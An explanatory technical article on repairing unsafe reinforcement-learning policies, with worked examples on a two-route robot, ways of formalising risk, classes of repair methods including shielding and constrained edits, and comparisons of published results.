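# Repairing unsafe policies in reinforcement learning: the methods and how to compare them

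## What does it mean to repair an unsafe policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers use it for robots, games and control problems where nobody can write down the right action for every situation. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet. Training favours whatever earns reward, so the agent learns a dangerous shortcut if it earns more than a safe detour. A robot that does its job quickly and well may still fall over in one run out of six.

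Repairing an unsafe policy means changing an existing policy until it meets a safety requirement that it failed, while trying to preserve as much of its useful behaviour as possible. Tacchella (2017), in *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning*, describes two tasks: verifying a policy, which means establishing bounds on its risk, and repairing it so that it complies with a stated bound. Both tasks need a mathematical definition of risk.

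### The task and an example

The agent's task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (a state holds everything relevant about the situation at one moment), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent picks action a in state s. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses a similar setup, with a probability distribution over the states in which an episode, a single run of the task, may start.

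The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. Because the return varies by chance, people usually report its average over many episodes. Many authors also discount it, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The following example uses the undiscounted sum.

A robot can take one of two routes from a start to a goal. The short route takes two moves, each with a 0.1 chance of a fall that ends the episode. The long route takes six moves, all safe. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward, and every move subtracts 1. The robot cannot turn back once it has set out on a route.

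On the short route, the first move always reduces the robot's return by 1. The robot makes the second move, which also reduces the return by 1, only if it is still upright, which happens with probability 0.9. It reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The average return is therefore 0.81 × 10 − 1 − 0.9 = 6.2, and the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The long route returns 10 − 6 = 4 with no chance of a fall. The trained policy takes the short route with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 0.1, so its average return is 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.98 and its risk of a fall is 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171.

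| Policy | Return | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | 6.2 | 0.19 |
| Always the long route | 4 | 0 |
| Trained policy | 5.98 | 0.171 |

Suppose the robot's owner will accept a risk of at most 0.05. The trained policy's risk is more than three times that limit.

Designers often give unsafe states a negative reward and hope that training strikes the right balance. If the owner did this with a penalty of 11 per fall, the short route would still have the higher return (6.2 − 0.19 × 11 = 4.11, against 4 for the long route). With a penalty of 12, the short route's return would drop to 3.92, below the long route's 4. Somewhere between these penalties, an agent that maximises return switches from a risk of 0.19 to a risk of 0, and no penalty makes it aim for 0.05. This is one reason to state the safety requirement separately from the reward.

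### Computing the risk

While the agent is still learning, its choices are open. Once the policy is fixed, they are just another source of chance, and one can merge them with the randomness of the environment:

Pπ(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The result is a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities and no decisions. From the start state, the robot falls with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, reaches the midpoint of the short route with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and reaches the first stage of the long route with probability 0.1.

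Call a state unsafe if the safety requirement says that the agent must not enter it. The risk of a state is then the probability that the chain, started there, ever reaches an unsafe state, and it satisfies three equations:

- risk(s) = 1 if s is itself unsafe;
- risk(s) = 0 if the chain cannot reach any unsafe state from s;
- risk(s) = Σₛ′ Pπ(s′ | s) · risk(s′) in every other state.

In the last line, the risk now is the average of the risks one step later, weighted by how likely each next state is. For the robot, a fall has risk 1, while the goal and every stage of the long route have risk 0. The midpoint of the short route has risk 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The start has risk 0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.171, which matches the earlier figure.

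The robot never revisits a state, so we can work backwards from the end. A chain with loops has no end to work back from, so we instead solve the equations together as a linear system with one unknown per state. The middle line, which sets the risk to 0 wherever harm is out of reach, is then needed to give a single solution. For example, if a robot parks in a safe corner forever, its next state is its present state, so the averaging rule alone would give "risk = risk", which any number satisfies.

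All this presupposes that somebody knows the transition probabilities. Without them, one has to estimate the risk from test runs.

Risk can also be measured without probabilities. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) gives a state the value 1 if it is a failure and otherwise the largest value among the states that may follow it under the policy. Because this takes the maximum instead of the average, the value is 0 if every possible run avoids failure and 1 if even one does not. The short route has a value of 1, and still would if the chance of a fall were one in a million.

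### Three safety requirements

Wachi and colleagues review seven common ways to write down a safety constraint. Three are enough for a discussion of repair, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

The strictest requirement is that the agent must never enter an unsafe state, so that its risk is exactly 0 from every possible starting state. This is convenient in practice because one can ignore how likely the outcomes are and consider only which of them can happen. For some tasks, however, no policy can meet this requirement. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues give the example of driving on icy roads, where nobody can guarantee safety but one would still want the car to stop at red lights.

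A weaker requirement allows some risk and caps it:

P(the agent ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ λ

λ is the risk bound, which is 0.05 for the robot. Wachi and colleagues call this requirement a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps of an episode together. They report that it is hard to optimise a policy directly under this constraint, and that most earlier work uses approximations or extra assumptions instead.

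The remaining requirement limits an expected cost. The designer defines a cost c(s, a) alongside the reward and sets a budget d:

E[Σₜ γ^t · c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

This form is popular largely because the left-hand side has the same structure as an average return, so existing algorithms need little adaptation. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car driving to a charging station, where the cost is the energy used and the limit is the battery's capacity. A policy can meet a limit on the average cost and still exceed it on many trips. If half of the trips use 70 per cent of the battery and the other half would need 120 per cent, the average is 95 per cent, which is within the limit, but the car runs out of charge on half of its trips.

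If each step in an unsafe state costs 1 and costs are not discounted, a cost budget is stricter than a risk bound of the same size. Every run that enters an unsafe state contains at least one unsafe step, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at least the probability of entering an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a budget of λ on unsafe steps guarantees a risk of at most λ. The converse does not hold. An agent that enters an unsafe state in 4 per cent of its runs, and spends ten steps there each time, has a risk of 0.04 but an expected cost of 0.4. It satisfies a risk bound of 0.05, but its expected cost is eight times a budget of 0.05.

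Even the guarantee that holds without discounting fails once costs are discounted. With γ = 0.9, an unsafe step at time 20 counts for only about 0.12, so a policy that is certain to cause harm at that step and no other would pass a budget of 0.15. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for robots, a suitably chosen cost can imply a bound on the probability of collision, but constraining the cost is not equivalent to constraining that probability. Repairs that "satisfy the constraint" may therefore offer different levels of safety, depending on how the constraint is defined.

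For the two-route robot, the expected number of falls happens to equal the risk, because a fall ends the episode and so no run contains more than one.

### Where the harm begins

An unsafe run ends in an unsafe state, but the decision to change often comes earlier in the run. For example, a car is moving at speed 5 along a row of cells towards a wall, with 20 free cells ahead. At each step the driver can raise or lower the speed by one or leave it alone, and the car then advances by as many cells as its speed. If the driver brakes from here, the car covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 more cells and stops before the wall. If the driver accelerates first, the car advances six cells, which leaves 14, but full braking then takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. The car hits the wall five steps later at speed 1, even though the driver brakes at every one of those steps.

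The safe region is the set of states from which some policy can avoid unsafe states with certainty. A fault is a decision, made in the safe region, that has a possible outcome outside it. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues introduced this notion of a fault in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (2025) because knowing that a run goes wrong does not show where. Suppose a car hits a wall, and the fault was accelerating five steps earlier. Retraining the policy to brake harder just before the wall would achieve nothing. If the car had turned a corner 27 steps before accelerating, the turn would not be a fault, because the crash was still avoidable then, even though the policy was already heading for it.

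One can compute the safe region by working backwards from the unsafe states. The procedure first marks all unsafe states. It then marks every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome that is already marked, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The unmarked states form the safe region. In the robot example, the procedure marks the fall first, then the midpoint of the short route, since the only move from there may end in a fall. The start stays unmarked because the long route is available, so taking the short route from the start is a fault. Schmalz and Jain analyse a version of this procedure and show that its running time grows only linearly with the size of the problem, but they consider it unusable in practice because large problems contain too many states to mark.

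A robot at the midpoint is outside the safe region and has lost the guarantee, but it still reaches the goal nine times out of ten. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a stricter category, the irrecoverable state, which is not yet unsafe but leads to a violation whatever the agent does. The speeding car is in such a state. The two categories coincide when each action has only one possible outcome, as in the car's case. If outcomes are random, an agent outside the safe region may still avoid a violation.

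Removing every fault makes a policy safe only if all the starting states lie in the safe region. Cascioli and colleagues prove this and point out that a run that starts outside the region may end in harm without containing any fault. For example, a robot placed at the midpoint has no better decision to make.

Removing a fault is not always sensible either. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of crossing a road at the risk of being hit by a meteorite, where insisting on certainty means never crossing. They suggest that under a risk bound, a fault should instead be a decision after which the agent can no longer satisfy the bound. By that definition, choosing the short route is still a fault when λ is 0.05, because a robot committed to it faces a risk of 0.19. But a policy that chose the short route in only one run out of five would meet the bound, with an overall risk of 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038.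 The bound applies to the policy as a whole, so a policy that randomises can meet it while sometimes making a decision that exceeds it on its own.

### Repair as an optimisation problem

Meeting the requirement is rarely the hard part. A robot that never moves never falls. What makes repair difficult is the second half of the task, keeping the useful behaviour, and there are two ways to state it. Write π for the original policy and π′ for the repaired one:

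- smallest change: minimise distance(π′, π) subject to the safety requirement;
- smallest loss: maximise return(π′) subject to the safety requirement.

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs the policy with a safety controller that overrides any action after which safety would become impossible. The repaired policy must never need overriding and, among the policies that meet this condition, should disagree least with the original over the states it visits. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) instead describes repair as modifying an unsafe policy so that it becomes safe while its returns stay high.

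For the two-route robot, a repair can adjust only the probability of taking the short route. Setting it to 0 gives a return of 4 and satisfies even the strictest requirement. Setting it to 0.2 gives a return of 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.44 and satisfies the bound of 0.05. The second repair is closer to the original policy and has a higher return, so minimising change and maximising return both favour it. These objectives can conflict if there is also a third route of five safe moves, with a return of 5, that the trained policy never discovered. A repair that maximises return will use this route, but minimising change gives no reason to use it and will carry over whatever else the original policy had failed to learn.

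There are two reasons to change a policy as little as possible. Zhou and colleagues point out that whoever repairs a policy may not know the objective on which somebody else trained it. If the original performed well, staying close to it is a stand-in for performing well. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues warn that repairing neural-network controllers also risks breaking behaviour that was already correct. A case that the original policy handled well but the repaired one does not is called a regression, as in software engineering. A small change seems less likely to cause one.

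The size of a change to a policy depends on what one counts. Jain and colleagues count the changed decisions along each possible run of the new policy and take the largest count. Cascioli and colleagues, who work with policies built from decision trees, minimise the change to the numbers stored in the trees. A tiny change to those numbers can alter decisions in many states, and a single changed decision can lower the return substantially. For example, sending the robot down the long route instead of the short one changes one decision and lowers the return by 2.2 points.

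Some definitions of repair also don't require the repaired policy to be safe. Cascioli and colleagues define a fix for a given list of faults as any policy that chooses a different action in each of the listed states. The new action might itself be a fault, so they search for faults again after every fix.

### Repair, safe training and safe exploration

Most research on safety in reinforcement learning is about training a safe policy from the beginning, whereas repair, as Boetius and Leue define it, makes an existing agent safe. The mathematical problem can look the same in both cases: maximise return subject to a safety requirement. Training the existing policy may have been expensive, and Boetius and Leue propose repair mainly to avoid repeating it. Somebody must also have seen the policy fail before deciding to repair it. Those failures are counterexamples, states or runs that show the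 policy violating the requirement, and a repair method can use them from the first step. A method that trains from scratch starts without a trained policy or counterexamples, though it also has no learned bad behaviour to overcome.

Safe exploration differs from repair in that the agent must avoid harm while it is still learning, which matters when the learning happens in the real world. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as applications in which a mistake during training may be unacceptable. Repair does not generally offer this protection. Boetius and Leue assume that the agent can practise in a simulation where unsafe behaviour has no consequences, and they require safety only once the agent is deployed. Anyone who repairs a policy by trying out changes on a physical robot must also solve the problem of safe exploration.

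Some training algorithms can also be used for repair. Mestres and colleagues propose one that, with high probability, keeps the violation of the safety constraint small throughout training if the initial policy is safe. If the initial policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards that same small level during training. When the algorithm starts from a finished but unsafe policy, it is a repair method of the second kind, because it seeks the best return within the constraint and has no term for staying close to the original policy.

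## What kinds of repair are there, and how were they first compared?

Repair methods differ in what they change and what information they require. Some rewrite the policy's action probabilities state by state, while others leave the policy unchanged and correct its actions as it runs. Some require the exact transition probabilities, while others need only a simulator or a few safe example runs. Sorting the methods by these two differences gives five classes.

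### Five classes of repair

The most direct repair adjusts the action probabilities in a model whose transition probabilities are known, because the risk can then be written as a formula in the action probabilities. For the two-route robot, the risk is 0.19x, where x is the probability of taking the short route. The risk is at most 0.05 when x is at most about 0.263, so the smallest repair lowers x from 0.9 to about 0.263. This leaves an average return of about 4.58. With many states the formula becomes unmanageable, so *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, by Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, lowers the risk in small local steps instead.

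Without a model, one can continue training the existing policy with a changed objective, such as a penalty for unsafe states or a limit on them. This takes a simulator and some way to score each run for safety. If the policy is a neural network, its decisions in all states depend on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so improving one decision can worsen others. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, add that such fine-tuning generally offers no guarantee that the repair will finish or even make progress. The policy may also become too cautious. In *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, two algorithms that train under a safety constraint always respected the oxygen limit but earned much less reward than agents whose actions were subject to an outside check (*Adaptive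 GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

A policy can also learn by imitating corrected runs, which are safe versions of runs that went wrong. For the speeding car, the corrected run would brake where the original accelerated. Corrections can come from a person, a slower but safer controller, or a search. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, find them without a human expert by using fuzz testing, a software engineering technique that tries many automatically generated inputs. Whatever the source, the policy can only imitate corrections that someone has found.

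Constrained edits change the policy's parameters, which are the weights in a neural network. The engineer lists some inputs and the outputs allowed for each, which requires knowing what those outputs should be. A solver then looks for a small change to the parameters that satisfies the whole list. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, note that existing methods can offer further guarantees if there are finitely many counterexamples and the network is piecewise linear. Some methods ensure that an edit affects only inputs close to the one it targets, and others ensure that the edit is as small as possible.

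Finally, one can override the policy at run time with a shield, a component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces those it judges unsafe. The trained policy doesn't change, but together with the shield it behaves like a new policy. The shield has to predict where an action may lead, so it can fail if its model is wrong. In the *Seaquest* experiments, shields that relied on the normal rate of oxygen use failed when the oxygen ran out faster than expected. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shielding framework that supports different levels of prior knowledge about the task and different guarantees.

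| Class | What it needs | What it guarantees | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting action probabilities | The transition probabilities for every state | The risk bound holds in the model | Large problems have too many states, and the model may be wrong |
| Further training | A simulator and a safety score or constraint | Usually nothing until somebody verifies the result | It can spoil good decisions or make the policy timid |
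| Learning from corrected runs | Safe versions of failed runs | Usually nothing until somebody verifies the result | Corrections may be scarce |
| Constrained edits | Access to the parameters, and the outputs required for chosen inputs | The chosen outputs meet their constraints | Acceptable outputs at single steps may not keep the whole run safe |
| Overriding at run time | A predictive model and a safe alternative action | Safety for as long as the model is right | It adds computation at every step and may intervene wrongly |

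Kresse and colleagues also divide repairs, regardless of class, into local methods, which work from constraints or counterexamples at a single step, and trajectory-level methods, which try to influence the run over many steps. A local rule against the speeding car hitting the wall in the next step would take effect too late, unless the method also had the full set of irrecoverable states. Computing that set exactly can be intractable, and no algorithm can do it in every case for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

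Trajectory-level methods can change the decision that caused the failure, but they typically study individual runs, so a guarantee for all possible runs requires a separate verification after the repair. Kresse and colleagues propose deriving the constraints from the failed verification. Their method, ReachECO, looks for a safe continuation from the point of failure and moves back one step at a time if it finds none. It is a constrained edit, but the constraints cover several steps of future behaviour.

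### The 2018 taxonomy

Classifications of repair are older than most of these methods. Shashank Pathak, Luca Pulina and Tacchella set out a taxonomy of possible repair approaches in an article published online in 2017 and in the journal *Applied Intelligence* in 2018.

The article grew out of a dispute about whether better training could make repair unnecessary. *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?* (2014) argues that it could not. According to this paper, training a robot for several objectives at once does not ensure that it behaves safely overall, and methods specific to learning produce deterministic policies (ones that always choose the same action in a given state), which are less flexible or less effective in practice. The paper instead proposed stating the safety requirement in a probabilistic logic and automatically repairing the policy until it complied. This worked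 only under certain restrictions on the set of states.

In *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2015) then described a three-stage cycle. A robot first learns a policy by reinforcement learning. Probabilistic model checking then uses an explicit model to compute how likely the policy is to violate the requirement. If that probability is too high, a greedy method changes the policy in local steps until it is low enough. Pathak and colleagues conceded that their earlier tests of this cycle had been "relatively simple and confined", and moved on to a setting where a robot interacts with people.

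In the 2018 comparison, Tacchella and his two co-authors tested the approaches in their taxonomy on an artificially generated domain with adjustable parameters. Researchers can use such a domain to produce many related problems and check whether a method's success depends on some peculiarity of a single task. The three concluded that their own methodology, based on model checking, was more effective than comparable ones.

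This conclusion is hard to assess because the full article is behind a paywall, and the public abstract doesn't name the classes or give the domain's parameters, the measurements or the results. Readers without access cannot check which approaches lost, by how much, or whether "more effective" means lower risk, higher return, a smaller change or a shorter running time. According to the article's public notes, the authors knew beforehand how likely each starting state was in all the case studies, although they explain how to estimate this from logs. Such knowledge helps a method that depends on an explicit model, but an engineer with a new robot may not have it.

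The authors' other publications don't fill the gap. Pathak and colleagues published detailed figures for a robot on square grids of different sizes, but they were testing a greedy repair of Markov chains, and the rival method they discussed also adjusts probabilities in a known model. Their results therefore don't show how methods of this class compare with further training or a shield.

### Three categories for neural-network controllers

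Lu and colleagues' more recent taxonomy covers only neural network policies that control physical systems. They classify repairs by whether demonstrations of correct behaviour are available and whether the repair takes place before or during operation. This gives three categories: offline fine-tuning guided by formal specifications, offline fine-tuning by imitation, and shielding.

A formal specification states the requirement in a logic that a computer can evaluate. Lu and colleagues use signal temporal logic, which also assigns each run a robustness score. Suppose an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe. If it comes within 2 metres of a limit but no closer, the score is 2, and if it strays 1 metre beyond a limit, the score is −1. Training can use this score as a reward, but the score depends on the whole run, while in a Markov decision process only the present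 state should matter. STLGym handles this by keeping a memory of earlier states during training. F-MDP instead adds flags to the state that record relevant facts, such as whether the vehicle is close to danger, but somebody who understands the system has to design them.

Two of these categories each match one of the five classes. Imitation corresponds to learning from corrected runs, and shielding to overriding at run time. Fine-tuning against specifications covers both further training and many constrained edits, since Lu and colleagues also include methods that change a network's parameters to remove a finite list of counterexamples. It makes sense to separate the two when comparing what repairs guarantee, because satisfying a constraint with a solver gives a guarantee about the listed inputs, whereas raising the average reward gives none about any particular input.

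The three-way division does not include adjusting action probabilities in a known model, probably because this method suits policies that store a separate set of probabilities for each state. A neural network has no such entries to change one by one.

Some methods belong to two classes under either scheme. Lu and colleagues cite a method by Majd and colleagues under both formal specifications and imitation. It adjusts the weights in one layer of the network so that the network copies a safe controller as closely as possible, subject to a constraint that keeps the outputs within a permitted range, so it is a constrained edit that learns from corrected runs. The minimal-deviation repair of Zhou and colleagues combines imitation with overriding, because the policy learns from the actions of the safety controller that would otherwise intervene. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic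 Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) describes a method that first trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour and then repairs its parameters using a penalty on unsafe behaviour. The copying resembles imitation, and the penalty amounts to a changed objective.

Boetius and Leue alternate between searching for counterexamples and modifying the policy to remove them. The modification could be further training or a constrained edit, so searching for counterexamples does not make a method a separate kind of repair.

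### A comparison on two control tasks

Lu and colleagues also tested methods from all three of their categories, and their figures are public. They used two simulated tasks. In one, the underwater vehicle had to stay within its limits for 30 seconds. The other was mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. The car fails if it doesn't reach the top in time, so only the underwater task concerns unsafe states.

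The researchers divided the possible starting states into small regions, 2,000 for the vehicle and 900 for the car. For some regions, a verifier proved that every run starting there succeeds; in others, test runs exposed failures. The researchers counted a region as repaired if none of its 100 sampled starting states still led to failure. They also counted how many regions lost their proof of success. For the shield, which does not alter the network, they counted individual starting states instead of regions. They compared these methods with their own, ISAR, which makes random changes to the weights and rejects any change that breaks a protected starting state.

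| Method | Failures repaired, underwater vehicle | Failures repaired, mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Further training with A2C | 70.5–81.3% | 11.1–11.5% |
| Further training with PPO | 69.5–80.2% | 6.5% |
| Further training with SAC | Almost none | 23.9–27.3% |
| Imitation | Fewer than ISAR | 4.8–6.7% |
| Shield | 26.6% of starting states | 3.1% of starting states |
| ISAR | 81.4% | 23.5% |

A2C, PPO and SAC are three widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms. The ranges cover both ways of turning the specification into a reward. SAC was useless on the underwater task but the best of the three on mountain car, where it explored enough to find that the car must first drive away from its goal. So the choice of algorithm within a class mattered as much as the choice of class.

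Some repairs also damaged parts of the policy that had worked. On mountain car, 89.1 per cent of the previously verified regions could no longer be verified after further training with SAC and STLGym, and the imitation methods did about as badly. On the underwater task, imitation lost no verified regions, but further training with A2C or PPO lost some. The shield caused failures from 4.9 per cent of the starting states where the underwater vehicle had succeeded and 41.8 per cent of those where the car had, because its predictions over many steps were inaccurate. ISAR lost no verified regions in either task.

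Much of this reflects how well each task provided what the methods need. The imitation methods had 471 corrected runs to learn from on the underwater task but only two on mountain car, because the controller meant to produce the corrections could rarely solve mountain car itself. Learning from the corrections took less than a second, but generating them took 3,103 seconds on the underwater task and 2,513 on mountain car. A better controller might have changed the ranking.

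The criterion also favoured ISAR, which Lu and colleagues designed to preserve verified regions. They acknowledge that none of the methods they compared it with was designed to do this. The reinforcement-learning methods were trained only on runs from failing starting states, so nothing in their training discouraged changes that made the policy fail in regions where it already worked.

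## Can a policy be repaired by adjusting its action probabilities in a known model?

An engineer who knows every transition probability can calculate how a change to the policy will affect the risk before making it. *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2011) turns this calculation into an optimisation problem. The method starts with a Markov chain that violates a requirement and marks the states whose outgoing probabilities the engineer can control. It then searches for the smallest change to those probabilities that makes the chain meet the requirement. The chain can describe any random process, such as a network protocol. To repair a policy, the engineer lets only the action probabilities change, because the policy has no control over how the environment responds.

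### Writing the risk as a formula

The method first adds an adjustable number, called a parameter, to each probability that may change. The trained policy in the two-route example takes the short route with probability 0.9. Write 0.9 + v for the adjusted probability, which leaves 0.1 − v for the long route. The three transitions out of the start then have these probabilities:

- fall at once: 0.1 × (0.9 + v) = 0.09 + 0.1v
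- reach the midpoint of the short route: 0.9 × (0.9 + v) = 0.81 + 0.9v
- set out on the long route: 0.1 − v

The changes 0.1v, 0.9v and −v add up to zero, so the probabilities still add up to 1. The midpoint has a risk of 0.1 and the long route has none, which gives

risk(v) = (0.09 + 0.1v) + 0.1 × (0.81 + 0.9v) = 0.171 + 0.19v

The last step is to minimise the size of the change, measured here by v², subject to 0.171 + 0.19v ≤ 0.05. The constraint holds when v is at most −0.121 / 0.19, or about −0.637. The smallest change that meets it gives the repair mentioned earlier, which takes the short route with probability 0.263 and has a return of 4 + 2.2 × 0.263 = 4.58. Return and risk both rise with the probability of taking the short route, so this policy also has the highest return that the bound allows.

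With several parameters, Bartocci and colleagues typically minimise a weighted sum of squares, w₁v₁² + w₂v₂² + …, where a large weight makes a parameter expensive to change. Their example is a procedure that simulates a die by tossing a coin three or more times. To make a 1 come up with probability at most 1/8, they bias three of the tosses by v₁, v₂ and v₃. The probability of a 1 becomes

(1 + 2v₁)(1 + 2v₂)(1 − 2v₃) / (6 − 4v₂ − 4v₃ − 8v₂v₃)

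which equals 1/6 when all three parameters are 0. The denominator appears because the procedure can return to an earlier toss.

Software can derive such a formula by removing states one at a time. Before removing a state s, it accounts for the paths through s by adding P(i, s) × P(s, j) / (1 − P(s, s)) to the probability of going from i to j, for every state i that leads to s and every state j that follows s. Each removal multiplies and divides expressions from earlier removals, so the formula keeps growing, and simplifying it requires finding common factors of large polynomials. According to Pathak and colleagues, this limits the approach to small models with a few parameters. A policy on a grid needs at least one parameter for every state with more than one available action, so it can need thousands.

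Even a single parameter can be slow to handle if there are many states. In a study of an attack on internet name servers, Bartocci and colleagues adjusted only the number of ports from which a server sends its requests. Deriving the formula took 0.39 seconds for a model with 10 states, about two minutes for 2,350 states and almost nine hours for 14,992.

The optimisation that follows can also fail to find a repair. The solver searches outwards from a starting point, normally the unchanged model, and may miss a repair that exists elsewhere. In other cases, no repair exists. Bartocci and colleagues give an example in which the probability to be reduced is (8v² + 2) / (4v² + 3). Its minimum is 2/3, at v = 0, so no adjustment can bring the probability below 2/3.

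### Lowering the risk in small steps

Pathak and colleagues avoid the formula. Their greedy algorithm always has a complete policy with ordinary numbers for probabilities, and it improves that policy locally:

1. Compute the risk of every state under the present policy by model checking.
2. If the risk at the start is at most λ, stop.
3. Find the most probable path from the start to an unsafe state, and look along it for a state whose probabilities still leave room for improvement. If there is none, try the next most probable path. If no path has such a state, stop.
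4. In the chosen state, move probability from more dangerous successors to less dangerous ones.
5. Return to step 1.

With the policy fixed, step 1 only requires solving a system of linear equations, which is feasible for much larger models than deriving a formula. In step 3, the algorithm gives priority to states near the end of the path, because repairing a late state could change which successors of an earlier state are dangerous and undo a repair already made there. In step 4, it gives priority to adjustments that stay close to the original probabilities. But the choice of state in step 3 doesn't account for the size of the adjustment, so the finished repair may not be the smallest one.

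The paper illustrates the procedure with an object and a robot that move between two places. The robot catches the object when they are in the same place, but a catch at place 2 is dangerous. At every step, the object stays or moves with equal probability. The robot stays at place 1 with probability 1/2 + x and at place 2 with probability 1/2 + y, where x and y start at 0 and must remain between −0.4 and 0.4. The object starts at place 1 and the robot at place 2. With x and y at 0, the risk of a dangerous catch is 1/2, both from this starting position and when their places are swapped.

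In the swapped state, the robot is at place 1. If it stays, the next state is either a harmless catch, with risk 0, or the same state, with risk 1/2, so the average risk is 1/4. If it moves, the next state is either the initial one, with risk 1/2, or a dangerous catch, with risk 1, so the average risk is 3/4. The robot should therefore stay more often. Setting x to 0.2 raises the probability of staying to 0.7 and lowers the average risk from 1/2 to 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.4.

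Recomputing the risks shows a larger benefit, because the robot may return to the swapped state several times and the better choice helps each time. The risk of that state is now 1/3, and the risk at the start falls from 1/2 to 4/9. The model is small enough to write the exact risk at the start as (1 − x + y) / (2 − x − y). Its lowest value within the limits is 0.1, at x = 0.4 and y = −0.4, so the algorithm could satisfy a bound of 0.2 but not one of 0.05.

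### What the algorithm guarantees

Pathak and colleagues prove that each local repair is sound, meaning that it lowers the risk of at least one state and doesn't raise the risk of any other. The repair must use valid probabilities and neither add nor remove transitions. In every state it alters, it must also lower the average risk of the next state, calculated with the old risks. The proof applies this averaging repeatedly. If following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards lowers the risk, following the new policy for two steps cannot raise it again, and the same holds for any number of steps.

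Their completeness theorem shows that in any endless sequence of local repairs, the amount of probability moved per repair shrinks towards zero. It also shows that once no local repair is possible, no other valid policy with the same transitions has a lower risk at the start. Therefore, if each repair moves at least some fixed amount of probability or as much as the limits allow, the algorithm finishes with a risk that is either within the bound or the lowest attainable.

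The second part of the theorem also requires that the probabilities in different states be independently adjustable, a condition the paper omits. Suppose an agent enters room A with probability 0.9 and room B with probability 0.1, and one parameter x controls both rooms, with a risk of 0.5 − x in A and 0.5 + x in B. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 would lower the overall risk from 0.5 to 0.42, but it doesn't qualify as a local repair because it raises the risk in B. Lowering x doesn't qualify either, because it raises the risk in A. The algorithm therefore stops at an overall risk of 0.5, although a better policy exists. This problem affects neural networks, which share weights across states, but not policies that store separate probabilities for each state.

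### Results on grids of up to a million cells

In the main test, a robot had to reach target cells on a square grid without entering "fatal" ones. Pathak and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and stopped any run after 2,700 seconds. In most runs they recomputed the risks after every local repair. For the two largest grids they also tried making 20 or 100 repairs before recomputing, and each batch counts as one step in the table.

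| Grid | Risk before | Risk after | Changed transitions | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 621 | 77 | 1.8 s |
| 64 × 64 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 427 | 53 | 3.2 s |
| 96 × 96 | 0.189 | 0.001 | 657 | 82 | 13.2 s |
| 128 × 128 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 640 | 80 | 23.7 s |
| 256 × 256 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 888 | 111 | 193 s |
| 512 × 512 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 480 | 60 | Over 2,700 s |
| 512 × 512, batches of 20 | 0.168 | 0 | 1,760 | 11 | 167 s |
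| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 24 | 3 | Over 2,700 s |
| 1,024 × 1,024, batches of 100 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 2,400 | 3 | 407 s |

The number of repairs grew much more slowly than the grid. The 256 grid has 28 times as many cells as the 48 grid but needed 111 repairs, compared with 77. Those 111 repairs changed fewer than 0.2 per cent of its transitions. Almost all the time was spent computing risks and choosing the next state, while changing the probabilities took a few thousandths of a second.

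Working in batches saves time but can make more changes than needed. On the 512 grid, the risk fell to 0 when 0.001 would have been enough, so some of the 1,760 changes were probably unnecessary. The run on the 1,024 grid ended with a risk of 0.036, 36 times the target. Pathak and colleagues count this run as completed within the time limit and do not explain why it stopped there.

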